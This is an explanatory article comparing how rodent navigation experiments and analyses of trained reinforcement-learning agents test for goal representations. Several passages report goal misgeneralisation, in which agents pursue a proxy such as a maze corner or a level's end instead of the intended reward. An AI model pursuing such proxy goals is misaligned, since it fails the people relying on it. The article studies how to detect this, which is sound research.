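# How rodent navigation research tests for goal representations, and what carries over to trained reinforcement learning agents

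## What it means for activity to represent a goal

A goal representation is activity in a brain or artificial neural network that stands for the place or outcome the animal or network is trying to reach. Neuroscientists look for such activity in rats and mice, mostly by recording neurons while the animals run to places where they have learned to expect food or water. Machine-learning researchers look for it in trained networks. Both groups have trouble isolating it because a goal nearly always occurs together with other things that also drive activity.

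A rat runs back and forth between wells 3 and 8 on a straight, two-metre track with ten water wells, because only those two currently give water. As it runs right toward well 8, a neuron fires. The neuron might represent well 8, or it might respond to the rat's location, direction or speed, to its expectation of a drink, or to the drink it just had at well 3. This neuron is hypothetical, but Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) recorded from rats running on this track in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, and a good part of their analysis goes into excluding such alternative explanations.

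### Brain areas and recordings

The best understood neurons in this field are place cells, which John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. According to *Space in the brain* (Hartley, Lever and colleagues, 2014), a place cell fires slowly through most of an environment and much faster when the animal enters one region, called the cell's place field. Different cells have different fields, so a researcher can work out quite accurately where the animal is by monitoring a small group of them.

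Poucet and Hok (2017) argue in *Remembering goal locations* that place cells probably do not carry the goal directly. A rat may need its goal in mind anywhere in the maze, so a cell that fired whenever the rat had its goal in mind would fire throughout the maze and lose its place field. Fields stay sharp while rats navigate. However, a place cell could keep its field and still fire more strongly inside it when the rat is pursuing one goal rather than another. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, found many cells that did roughly this when the set of rewarded wells changed. They also found that most place cells on a linear track fire quite differently in the two running directions, so our imaginary neuron could stay quiet on the way back from well 8 and still be an ordinary place cell.

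The other two relevant areas are in the frontal lobe: the orbitofrontal cortex on its underside, above the eyes, and the medial prefrontal cortex on its inner face, where the two hemispheres meet. Poucet and Hok describe medial prefrontal neurons whose firing clusters around goal locations. One would also expect to find reward signals in both areas. Klein-Flügge, Bongioanni and Rushworth (2022), in *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, review a long line of work linking activity there to the value of choices, though they note that some researchers now doubt this link for the orbitofrontal cortex. In rats, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* traces the effects of silencing the orbitofrontal cortex to the loss of a signal about how good an outcome was. The rat's expectation of a drink is therefore a serious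 rival explanation for a neuron's firing in this area.

Experimenters record neural activity by implanting fine electrodes that pick up the brief voltage pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons. Software uses the spikes' shapes to assign them to single neurons, and the number of spikes from a neuron in a short window gives its firing rate. Basu and colleagues used tetrodes, which are bundles of four wires, and recorded between 68 and 328 orbitofrontal neurons at a time. Neuropixels silicon probes have 384 recording channels, and *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with four times as many. Two of those probes in one mouse recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session. That is still a tiny sample of a brain, so failing to find a goal signal in it is weak evidence that the animal has none.

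### Policies, activations, reward and value

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. A rat is an agent, but machine-learning researchers usually use the word for a program. The program contains a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in what the agent observes, such as the pixels of a game screen, and outputs a choice of action. The agent's policy is the rule the network implements for choosing actions based on observations. An activation is the number that one unit of the network holds at one moment, and is the closest equivalent to a neuron's firing rate. Someone who has the network's weights can record every activation at every step, while a neuroscientist can't record every neuron in a rat's brain.

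Many such agents learn by reinforcement. The agent tries actions, a score called the reward comes back, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. In chess, to take an example from Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Value is the reward the agent can expect from its present state onward, with later rewards counting for less:

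V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₖ is the reward k steps from now and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 and a single reward of 1, a state five steps from the reward has a value of about 0.59, and a state one step away has a value of 0.9. Value rises on the way to any reward, so a unit that tracks only value can easily be mistaken for one that tracks the approach to a particular goal.

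An agent's training reward does not establish what goal the agent learned. The reward shaped the network's weights, but after training the network can go on acting with nothing computing a reward. The weights contain a policy that scored well in the training situations, and usually many different policies would have. For example, researchers trained one maze-solving agent in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. Heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earn about the same reward in those mazes, so the reward does not reveal which of the two the agent learned. Animal experiments have the same gap. Amir and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a subject's preferences match those implied by the reward the experimenter designed.

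Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal other than the one its training reward was meant to teach. The term dates to work published in 2022. In that work, game-playing agents that had always found a coin at the far end of a level often kept running there after the experimenters moved the coin.

### Current and standing goals

The current goal is the place or outcome that the animal or agent is pursuing now, whether or not it is rewarded. When our rat leaves well 3, its current goal is well 8, and after it drinks there, its current goal is well 3 again. If it heads for well 6 by mistake, its current goal is well 6, even though that well is dry. The standing goal is the set of places or outcomes that stays rewarded over many journeys. On the track, this set is wells 3 and 8, whichever way the rat is running, until the experimenter switches the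 water to another pair.

The distinction between a standing goal and the next destination matters because activity can carry information about one without the other. In their medial prefrontal recordings, Golipour and colleagues could read out which set of wells was in force but not which well the rat would visit next. They call the standing goal the "goal state", so anyone who takes that term to mean the destination will get the result backwards.

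### What else the activity could be

| What goes along with the goal | On the run to well 8 | In an artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The run covers the same stretch of track each time | The agent's square in the maze |
| Movement | Running direction, speed, acceleration | The action it is about to take |
| Length and progress | Five wells to cover, some of them already behind | Steps taken, steps remaining |
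| Recent past | The last drink was at well 3 | Earlier observations still held in memory |
| Expected reward | Water is getting nearer | The network's own estimate of value |
| Sensory cues | Anything the rat can see or smell at the well | The goal object's pixels in the input |
| Time and context | Thirst fades over a session | The particular level or prompt |

The animal may also reach the right place without representing that place at all. *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* (Bermudez-Contreras, Clark and Wilber, 2020) distinguishes three ways of reaching a goal: following a cue that marks it, performing a fixed sequence of actions, and using an internal map. A rat that has learned to turn round, run right and stop after a certain number of strides will reach well 8 every time, but its neurons may represent only this routine and nothing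 about the well.

### Three claims of rising strength

When researchers report that some activity represents a goal, they may be claiming any of these:

1. Goal information can be read from the activity.
2. The activity still tracks the goal when the things that go along with the goal are held fixed.
3. Behaviour depends on that activity.

Information theory makes the difference between claim 1 and claim 2 precise. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general scheme. Let g be the goal, r the recorded activity and c something correlated with the goal, such as running direction. The entropy H(g) is the uncertainty about the goal in bits, and the mutual information I(r; g) = H(g) − H(g|r) is how much knowing the activity reduces that uncertainty. Claim 1 is that I(r; g) is above zero. Claim 2 is that I(r; g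 | c) is above zero, which means that knowing the activity reduces uncertainty about the goal even when c is already known.

On the track, wells 3 and 8 are the goal equally often, so H(g) is one bit. A neuron that fires whenever the rat runs right, regardless of which well it is heading for, carries that whole bit and passes the first test perfectly. But once the running direction is known, no uncertainty about the goal remains, so I(r; g | c) is zero for every neuron, including a true destination neuron. No analysis of that block of trials can therefore tell the two kinds of neuron apart.

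Moving the water can help separate a destination signal from a direction signal. Suppose it moves from wells 3 and 8 to wells 3 and 6. Rightward runs then end at 8 in one block and at 6 in the other, and a neuron that encodes only direction fires the same way in both. But the runs also differ in length, five wells against three. A block with wells 1 and 6 gives a rightward run of five wells that ends at 6, but that run starts at a different well. On a line, the start, direction and length together determine the destination, so researchers cannot vary the goal while holding all three constant. They can only hold one or two fixed at a time. They can also test whether the activity for well 6 stays the same when the rat comes from well 1, from well 3 or from the other side. A neuron that passes this test might be combining start, direction and length internally, but even then it is hard to see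 why its activity should not count as a destination signal.

Pohl and colleagues show what happens when somebody forgets a variable. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red and every unripe one green, activity that responds to colour will look like a representation of ripeness, and only apples that are green when ripe will expose it. The result of a test for claim 2 is therefore always relative to the list of correlates that the experimenters thought of. (The vocabulary is unsettled. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) uses "specificity" for a response that survives controlling for a confound, while for Pohl and colleagues the same word means how much of the variation in a response the feature explains.)

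### What decoders and interventions contribute

The usual tool for claims 1 and 2 is a decoder, a classifier that learns to predict a variable from recorded activity and is then tested on trials it has not seen. Machine-learning papers call it a probe. Researchers normally keep it simple, often linear, so that it does little more than add up weighted firing rates. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the retina as an example. The retina's output contains the information needed to identify an object, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. A powerful enough decoder would do that processing itself, so its success would be little evidence of what the rest of the brain can extract.

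*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) observes that if a simple function can already recover a variable from the input, recovering it from a network's activations shows nothing about what the network has computed. For example, when an agent sees its maze from above, the cheese's position is already in the pixels. Decoding that position from an early layer shows that the network kept the information, but not that the agent is pursuing the cheese. Researchers can control for this by training the same kind of decoder on the raw input and checking whether it does as well.

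Even a decoder that passes all these checks does not test claim 3. *Decoding the Brain* rejects the inference from successful decoding to representation, and Baker and colleagues give one reason: a state can hold relevant information in a convenient format without the system using it. Finding out whether the system uses it requires intervening on the activity and observing what the animal or agent does. In rats, researchers usually suppress or drive neurons with light or drugs. In a network, they can overwrite chosen activations with exact values, such as those from a run toward a different goal.

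An intervention alone, like a decoder alone, can't establish that activity represents a goal. If silencing some neurons makes a rat miss well 8, those neurons matter for getting there, but they may have carried its sense of direction or its desire for water. Decoding with the correlates held fixed tests what the activity represents, and intervening tests whether anything depends on it. Both results are needed for the same activity. The most convincing result would be that replacing the pattern for well 8 with the pattern for well 6 sends the rat to well 6. A null result also needs careful interpretation because, as Baker and colleagues note, activity can have its effect later, through memory.

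Not everyone needs all three claims. Baker and colleagues describe similar levels and say that the later ones are no more correct than the earlier ones, but serve different research projects. Claim 2 may be enough for someone who only wants to predict where an agent will go next, provided the new situations resemble the tested ones, but someone who wants to change where it goes needs claim 3.

All three require a label for what is being represented, and that label is unusually hard to get for goals. Pohl and colleagues limit their scheme to representations of the state of the world and exclude goals, because a goal can be present whatever state the world is in. An experimenter can decide which apple to put on the table and which well to fill, but not which well the rat wants. The label "goal: well 8" on a trial must therefore be inferred from what the rat does.

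## Establishing from behaviour which goal is being pursued

To decode "well 8" from a rat's neurons, a decoder must be trained on runs in which the rat was heading for well 8. Labelling each run by the well where it ended is not enough to identify these runs, because a rat that is only carrying out a memorised routine ends up there too. To distinguish the two cases, psychologists put the animal in a situation where the rival explanations predict different behaviour, and observe what it does before it can learn anything new there.

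### Place or turn

In the 1940s Edward Tolman and his colleagues asked what a rat has learned when it reliably finds food in a maze. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the experiments that followed. Tolman's maze was shaped like a plus sign. Rats started from the north or south arm and found food in the east or west arm. In the place task the food stayed in one arm, so the correct turn depended on where the rat started. In the response task the food moved with the starting point, so the same turn always led to food. Rats learned the place task much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that rats learn to orient toward a goal more easily than they learn to turn right.

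That comparison shows which task is easier, but not what a particular rat has learned. Blodgett and McCutchan therefore designed a version that a rat could solve by learning either a turn or a place, with the starting arm and food arm kept the same throughout training. They then gave a probe trial, which changes the situation so that the two solutions lead to different arms. They moved the only landmark in the room, a reflective disc, to the opposite side, and most rats still made their usual turn. The design was flawed because a rat that followed the disc might have learned only to run toward it. Later experimenters filled the room with objects and started the rat from the opposite arm instead. A rat trained from the north with food in the west has been turning right. If it starts from the south and turns right again, into the east arm, it learned the turn (an egocentric strategy). If it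 turns left, into the west arm, it learned the place (an allocentric strategy).

Most rats go to the place after limited training but repeat the turn after extensive training. Bare rooms and stress also make the turn more likely. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are not by nature either place learners or response learners, which largely ended the dispute. The effect of training matters for neural recordings because the same rat on the same path may aim at a place early in an experiment and execute a turn later, with no change in how often it gets the food. Probe trials should therefore be run close in time to the recordings.

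A probe trial changes the rat being tested, because the rat learns from whatever it finds at the end. By contrast, researchers can run a trained network with frozen weights through thousands of altered mazes without changing it, as long as they clear any memory it carries between mazes. For the maze agent that might be pursuing either the cheese or the corner, moving the cheese away from the corner is a probe trial of this kind.

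A rat that passes the place test may be going to that place out of habit rather than to get the food.

### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on what the animal gets from it. The experimenter makes the outcome less attractive without letting the animal practise the action, then observes whether the animal performs the action less often.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. The usual method is to let the rat eat the food and then inject lithium chloride, which makes it ill. When both groups got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food, and the rats with an aversion to the earned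 food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite or some other general effect of the treatment can't explain the difference. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced.

The test has to be unrewarded. If the lever delivered the devalued food, a rat could learn during the test that pressing now has an unpleasant result, and it would press less whether or not it had been thinking of the food before. In *Stimulus control of habits*, for example, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as controls without the aversion when no pellets came, but less than the controls once pellets came again. A rewarded test alone would have wrongly suggested that these rats had been pressing to get the pellets.

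Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it drops after devaluation and habitual if it persists. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains that a rat with a habit keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse if offered it. On the standard account, the surroundings trigger the press directly, and the pellet plays no part.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had an hour of free access to one of two foods, then ten minutes with both actions available and no reward. Afterwards they could eat either food, which let the experimenters check that the devaluation had worked. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested every mouse twice, once after it had filled up on the flavour it had worked for and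 once after it had filled up on a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. This design is better for a recording study because researchers can classify each animal whose neurons they record.

The amount of training does not reliably show whether a rat is pursuing a goal, so the test is still needed. According to Bouton, about 360 pairings of press and pellet can produce a habit when rats press freely for long sessions, but rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after some 1,054 pairings. Predictability mattered in the tone procedure. Rats formed a habit when they earned a pellet in every tone, but not when they earned one in only half the tones.

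A rat that keeps pressing after its reward has been devalued isn't necessarily acting out of habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which Balleine and Dickinson gave thirsty rats one session of pressing for sucrose and then one injection. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again between the injection and the test. Without that taste, they apparently hadn't learned that they disliked it. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, similarly found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on unrewarded pressing unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets in that less hungry state.

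Rescorla got a different result. A single pairing with illness reduced the relevant action without a second taste of the reward. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the distance between action and reward explained the conflict, so they trained 16 rats to pull a chain and press a lever in sequence, in one order or the other. After one pairing of sucrose with illness, the rats did less of the second action, which came just before the sucrose, but no less of the first. In a second experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action as well. So a rat can look goal-directed at the end of a sequence and habitual at its beginning, on the same day and for the same reward. In a maze, a test at the food well may be weak evidence of what controlled the turn several seconds earlier.

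### Devaluation for a network with frozen weights

An agent has learned to fetch cheese for a reward of 1, and its trainers then change the reward to −1. If the weights are frozen and the agent doesn't observe the reward, the network receives the same pixels, computes the same activations and still fetches the cheese. This would happen whether the agent had been pursuing cheese or repeating a learned sequence of turns, so its failure to stop doesn't show which it was doing. The agent is like a rat that has had the injection but hasn't tasted the sucrose since, except that the agent has no way to learn that the reward has changed.

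A devaluation test requires the agent to have some way of learning that the reward has lost its value. Some agents can learn this without any change to their weights, because they read instructions or keep a memory of recent rewards. A language model, for example, can read that cheese is now worthless. The test makes sense for such an agent unless it has already practised the same combination of message and maze, in which case it may only have memorised what to do.

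For other agents, the researchers have to unfreeze the weights for a while. A close copy of the rat experiment would look like this:

| Step | Rat | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Pressing a lever brings a pellet | Touching a switch makes cheese appear |
| Devalue | Pellets and illness, with no lever present | Cheese and a penalty, with no switch present |
| Test | Lever present, no pellets | Weights frozen again, switch present, no cheese |
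| Check | Offer pellets and see whether the rat refuses them | Put the agent next to cheese and see whether it keeps away |

The switch is included because a rat can't see the pellet while it decides whether to press, whereas most maze agents see the cheese from the first step. After the penalty, an agent that can see the cheese might avoid anything that looks like it, and this would be mistaken for sensitivity to the outcome. A second copy of the agent, penalised for some other object, would serve the same purpose as Adams and Dickinson's control group.

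Even then, a positive result is weaker evidence than it is in a rat, because retraining adjusts the same weights that choose the agent's actions everywhere and may directly change its response to the switch. A negative result is also inconclusive. Ordinary training does not require a network to connect what it learned about cheese with what it learned about switches, so the agent could have represented the cheese as its goal throughout and still not make the connection.

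### Preferences of 298 maze agents

Choice tests need no retraining, and Brown and Young (2026) ran them on a large scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents saw an 8 × 8 maze as an image and earned 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in red, blue or black, which makes 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of it on a second goal, with a separate copy for each of the eight red or black objects. That gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. They also trained agents with a distractor in the maze, an object that earned nothing, which brought the total to 298. The 190 training pipelines they mention are probably those with a distractor, since 108 and 190 make 298 and they trained each agent only once.

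They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. A new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, and each agent got 100 episodes per pair. Training did not require sensible behaviour in these mazes, so an agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

To see whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave every object a score s for each agent and assumed that

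P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than ten percentage points. This figure is an average over all 298 agents (297 in one caption), although they report it in their discussion of the 108 trained without distractors.

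The agents' preferences often didn't match the training goal as a person would describe it. An agent trained on a red cross mainly went to crosses, whatever their colour. An agent trained on a red diamond mainly went to red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Both had earned their reward by reaching the only object in the maze, so their training scores didn't show this mismatch.

Agents also kept their preferences for old goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue and diamonds, and the other two-stage agents showed the same pattern. By contrast, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, two goals that share a feature, came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

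Brown and Young's latent policy gradients model accounts for both effects. It describes an agent by ten numbers, w, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. The value of an object with features φ is v = φ · Sw, where the matrix S captures how readily the agent learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The agent reaches a lone goal with probability P = e^v / (1 + e^v). Simulated training increases P + τh(P), where h(P) is the entropy of the outcome and τ sets how far the agent falls short of always reaching the goal. The derivative of this sum with respect to P is 1 − τv, so learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.

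In a simplified case, every feature is equally easy to learn, no feature is confused with another, all values start at zero and τ is 1. Training on an object then adds equal amounts to the values of its colour and shape until they sum to 1.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

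Blue and diamond keep their values in the second row because nothing in the second stage lowers them. In the third row, red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so only half the usual learning remains, and the cross gets a quarter. Brown and Young note that this resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which a cue that already predicts the reward blocks learning about a new one.

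The model used 57 fitted constants, shared by all the agents, to predict choice frequencies for training histories that weren't used to fit it. Its average error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.153, where 0 is perfect. Assuming that all outcomes were equally likely gave 0.368. A version that considered only the last training stage did clearly worse than the full model, at 0.207, but one that ignored the order of the stages came close, at 0.155. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore depends a good deal on knowing its earlier goals but mostly not on knowing their order, although order can make a large difference when two goals share a feature.

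These results come from one type of network on one kind of maze, and each agent was trained only once, so a difference between any two could be luck. The scores also can't serve as labels for a decoder, because they summarise an agent over many episodes, and training a decoder requires knowing which goal the agent was pursuing in each one. An agent that reaches the diamond first may have come across it by chance on the way to the cross. Episodes in which it passes a nearer cross to get to the diamond would be much safer to label. A consistent ranking also doesn't show that anything in the network represents a goal, since visual filters that respond more strongly to crosses than to rings might be enough to produce it.

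### What behaviour leaves open

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the ambiguity between cheese and corner precisely. It calls a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal, such as the corner, is also optimal for the true goal, such as the cheese. Suppose that 1% of training mazes are distinguishing and that the best possible score in any maze is 1. A policy that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well produce this policy. The paper proves that such a policy can exist, but the proof does not show that training tends to find it.

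Anyone who suspects the corner can move the cheese. Some ambiguities, however, survive every choice test. Take a reward r and any function Φ that assigns a number to each place, and define a new reward for moving from s to s′:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a reward r′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward r whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ gives each place a number. If Φ is closeness to a particular well, r′ roughly adds reward for each step toward the well and subtracts it for each step away. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these extra terms is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Both rewards therefore rank all policies identically in any maze, so we can't tell from an animal's choices which one it maximises. Neural recordings might distinguish them, because the expected discounted future reward from each place differs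 by Φ. That difference probably doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict where the animal will go.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do, because the agent's beliefs are hidden. Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. A blood-pressure variable is 1 in two of the types and 0 in the other three, and the system knows how well each treatment works at each value. Then a second drug sets the variable to 1 in every patient. Under one internal model of the disease, treatment 1 will now help 80% of patients and treatment 0 will help 20%. Under another, treatment 1 will help 40% and treatment 0 will help 80%. The observer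 can't tell which model the system has, and so which treatment it will choose, because the models differ only about the three types of patient in whom the variable had always been 0.

Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision after such a change. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if the new value was already common in training. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can rule out nothing. Not knowing the agent's goal weakens the observer's conclusions further. An observer who knows the system's goal can infer from its behaviour that its preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the system pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well, this lower bound falls to −0.64. With no known link between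 proxy and outcome, the bound is −1, the bottom of the scale, so it excludes nothing. The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the bound were above zero. These results assume an agent that always picks what its own model rates best, and the observer can rule out even less for a less consistent agent.

Bellot and colleagues trace the remaining uncertainty to not knowing the agent's internal mechanisms, and they show that assumptions about the causal structure tighten the limits. Recorded activations could supply some of that missing knowledge. If a maze agent's choices depend on activity that tracks the cheese's position and not the corner's, that is a reason to expect it to pursue the cheese in mazes nobody has tried. The activations might also reveal a goal that no experimenter thought to test for, like the useless keys that attract one language-model agent. But if the cheese was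 in the corner on every run used to train a decoder, the decoder's success can't show whether the agent was pursuing the cheese or the corner.

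## Separating the goal from position and direction of movement

Animals usually face their goal and walk straight toward it, so a decoder meant to detect the goal may be detecting heading or movement instead. To separate these, experimenters compare runs that pass through the same place in the same direction but end at different goals.

### Splitter cells

*Hippocampal neurons encode information about different types of memory episodes* (Wood, Dudchenko and colleagues, 2000) reports recordings from the hippocampus of rats that alternated between left and right turns on a modified T-maze. After each turn the rat looped back to the bottom of a central stem, so it ran up the stem in the same direction before every turn. Two-thirds of the cells fired differently on the stem depending on which turn came next. *Trajectory encoding in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex* (Frank and colleagues,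 2000) reports the same kind of firing in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Neuroscientists call these neurons splitter cells.

Small differences in behaviour on the stem can produce false splitters, since a rat about to turn left may already be running closer to the left edge. The review *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reports that 94% of the place cells active on the stem of Wood's maze fired differently before left turns than before right turns. Controlling for running speed, head direction and sideways position reduced this to 67%.

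The remaining difference could reflect the past path, the planned path or the goal. A rat that alternates correctly turns left only after a trip to the right, so a cell that fires before left turns may only be responding to the previous trip. Remembering that trip is also enough to solve the task. In *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning*, simulated agents performed a five-location version of the task. They formed two internal states for the same location, depending on where they had come from, and used them to choose where to go next. A decoder could therefore predict the next move from these states, even though only the past path determined them.

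Frank's W-shaped maze made it possible to separate the effects of where a rat had come from and where it was going, and the rat's past location affected more place fields. *Prospective and Retrospective Memory Coding in the Hippocampus* (Ferbinteanu and Shapiro, 2003) cites 13 of 81 place fields that depended on where the rat had come from, compared with 3 of 83 that depended on where it was going.

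Ferbinteanu and Shapiro ran rats on a plus-shaped maze like Tolman's. Each trial started in the north or south arm, in an unpredictable order, and the food stayed in the east or west arm until the rat found it reliably. If a cell fires differently in the same start arm on runs to different goals, the difference must reflect the future or the current block of trials. If it fires differently in the same goal arm on runs from different starts, the difference must reflect the past. After excluding place fields where the rat's direction, speed or position differed between the runs, they found that 58% of fields in the start arms and 69% in the goal arms depended on the journey. A looser definition of a place field lowered these figures to 35% and 56%, but the future still clearly had an effect.

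Choosing the goal at random on every trial also makes it independent of what came before. *Parahippocampal neurons encode task-relevant information for goal-directed navigation* (Gonzalez and Giocomo, 2024) did this with a light that told rats which of two branches held milk. The light is then correlated with the goal. The paper also reports that neurons in and around the entorhinal cortex tended to fire more when the rat had mistakenly entered the branch the light ruled out, so a difference in firing between the two cues was partly a response to errors.

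None of these mazes separates the goal from the route. On the plus maze, a run from south to west and a run from south to east differ in destination, turn and path. Grieves, Wood and Dudchenko (2016), in *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, built a maze in which rats ran from a start box to a left, centre or right goal box and could reach the centre box by two routes, one from each side. A cell that encodes the destination should fire alike at the start of both routes to the centre box.

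Of 48 cells with a clear preference on the shared first stretch, 46 preferred a single route and only 2 fired alike for both routes to the centre box. However, 15 of the 46 preferred the route to the left or right box. Each of those boxes had only one route, so these cells could have encoded either the route or the goal. Excluding them still leaves 31 cells that preferred one of the two centre routes, against 2 that fired alike for both. The rats apparently did know that the centre box was a single place, since firing inside it was more similar across the two routes than firing in any two different boxes.

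The result may depend on the training, in which a transparent barrier closed one of the centre routes at a time and could have pushed the rats to learn routes. Grieves and colleagues trained other rats without the barrier, but most of them settled on one route and hardly used the other. An experiment designed to find goal activity should therefore make well-practised paths useless.

### The Honeycomb maze

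The Honeycomb maze does this by changing the available path on every trial. The original had 37 hexagonal platforms, according to *Rodent maze studies*. Ormond and O’Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, used 61, which together form a hexagon about two metres wide. Each platform moves up and down separately. A trial goes like this:

1. The experimenter puts the rat on a raised platform. The others are about 30 cm lower, so the rat has to stay where it is.
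2. Two neighbouring platforms rise. Software picks them almost at random, but at least one is always closer to the goal than the rat is.
3. The rat steps onto one of them. Once it has stayed there for five seconds, the other two platforms sink.
4. The rat waits another 4 to 10 seconds, and then the next pair rises.

This continues until the rat reaches the unmarked goal platform. The experimenters put down a bowl of honey-flavoured corn flakes only after the rat arrives. After every four trials, they wipe the maze with alcohol and rotate it by 30° so that the rat can't follow a scent trail.

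Often neither platform lies in the direction of the goal, and the rat has to choose the better detour, so it spends much of a trial moving away from the goal or sideways relative to it. While it waits, it turns to look in all directions. Recordings from a single platform can therefore include moments when the rat faces the goal and others when it faces away. A run along a track almost never provides both.

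Ormond and O'Keefe recorded 456 place cells from five rats. They suspected that some of these cells also responded to which way the rat faced relative to a particular point in the room. To find that point for each cell, they tried 986 candidates. For each candidate, they calculated the rat's head direction relative to it at every spike, corrected for how long the rat had faced each way, and measured how tightly the angles clustered. The best of 986 candidates will show some clustering by chance, so they repeated the whole search on 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. They accepted a cell only if its best candidate gave tighter clustering than the best candidate in 95% of the shuffles. The cell also had to pass a second test in which they shifted the spikes in time.

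In all, 142 cells (31%) passed. If one draws such a cell's average heading at each place as an arrow, the arrows are organised around the chosen point, which Ormond and O'Keefe call a convergence sink. Sinks lay all over the maze and even beyond its edge, and some cells fired most when the sink was beside or behind the rat, so a single cell's sink does not reveal the goal. But in four of the five rats the sinks were densest around the goal, and the arrows summed over all these cells converged close to it. When the same rats searched the maze for scattered food, only 13% of place cells had a sink, and the sinks no longer clustered around the goal.

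With only one goal, the cells might have been responding to something else near that platform, so Ormond and O'Keefe moved the goal during a session. In four rats, the sinks were closer to the old goal before the switch and closer to the new one afterwards. This shift occurred mostly because different cells had sinks after the switch. Of the 28 cells that had a sink both before and after, 64% had a sink that moved toward the new goal. The cells' place fields shifted only slightly, so the sinks did not simply follow the fields.

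The fifth rat kept returning to the old goal and stopped running before it had completed enough trials for the comparison. It was apparently still pursuing the old platform while the food was at the new one, so a full set of these error trials could have shown whether the location of the sinks depends on where the rat is trying to go or on where the food is.

### Theta sweeps

While a rat moves, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls 6 to 12 times a second, a rhythm called theta. Within each cycle, place cells with fields at or just behind the rat's location usually fire first, followed by cells with fields further ahead. If a decoder estimates the rat's position every few milliseconds, the estimate starts near the rat, moves outward, and starts near the rat again in the next cycle. Each outward run is called a theta sweep. On a track, the sweep points forward, which is both the direction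 the rat is heading and the direction of the goal.

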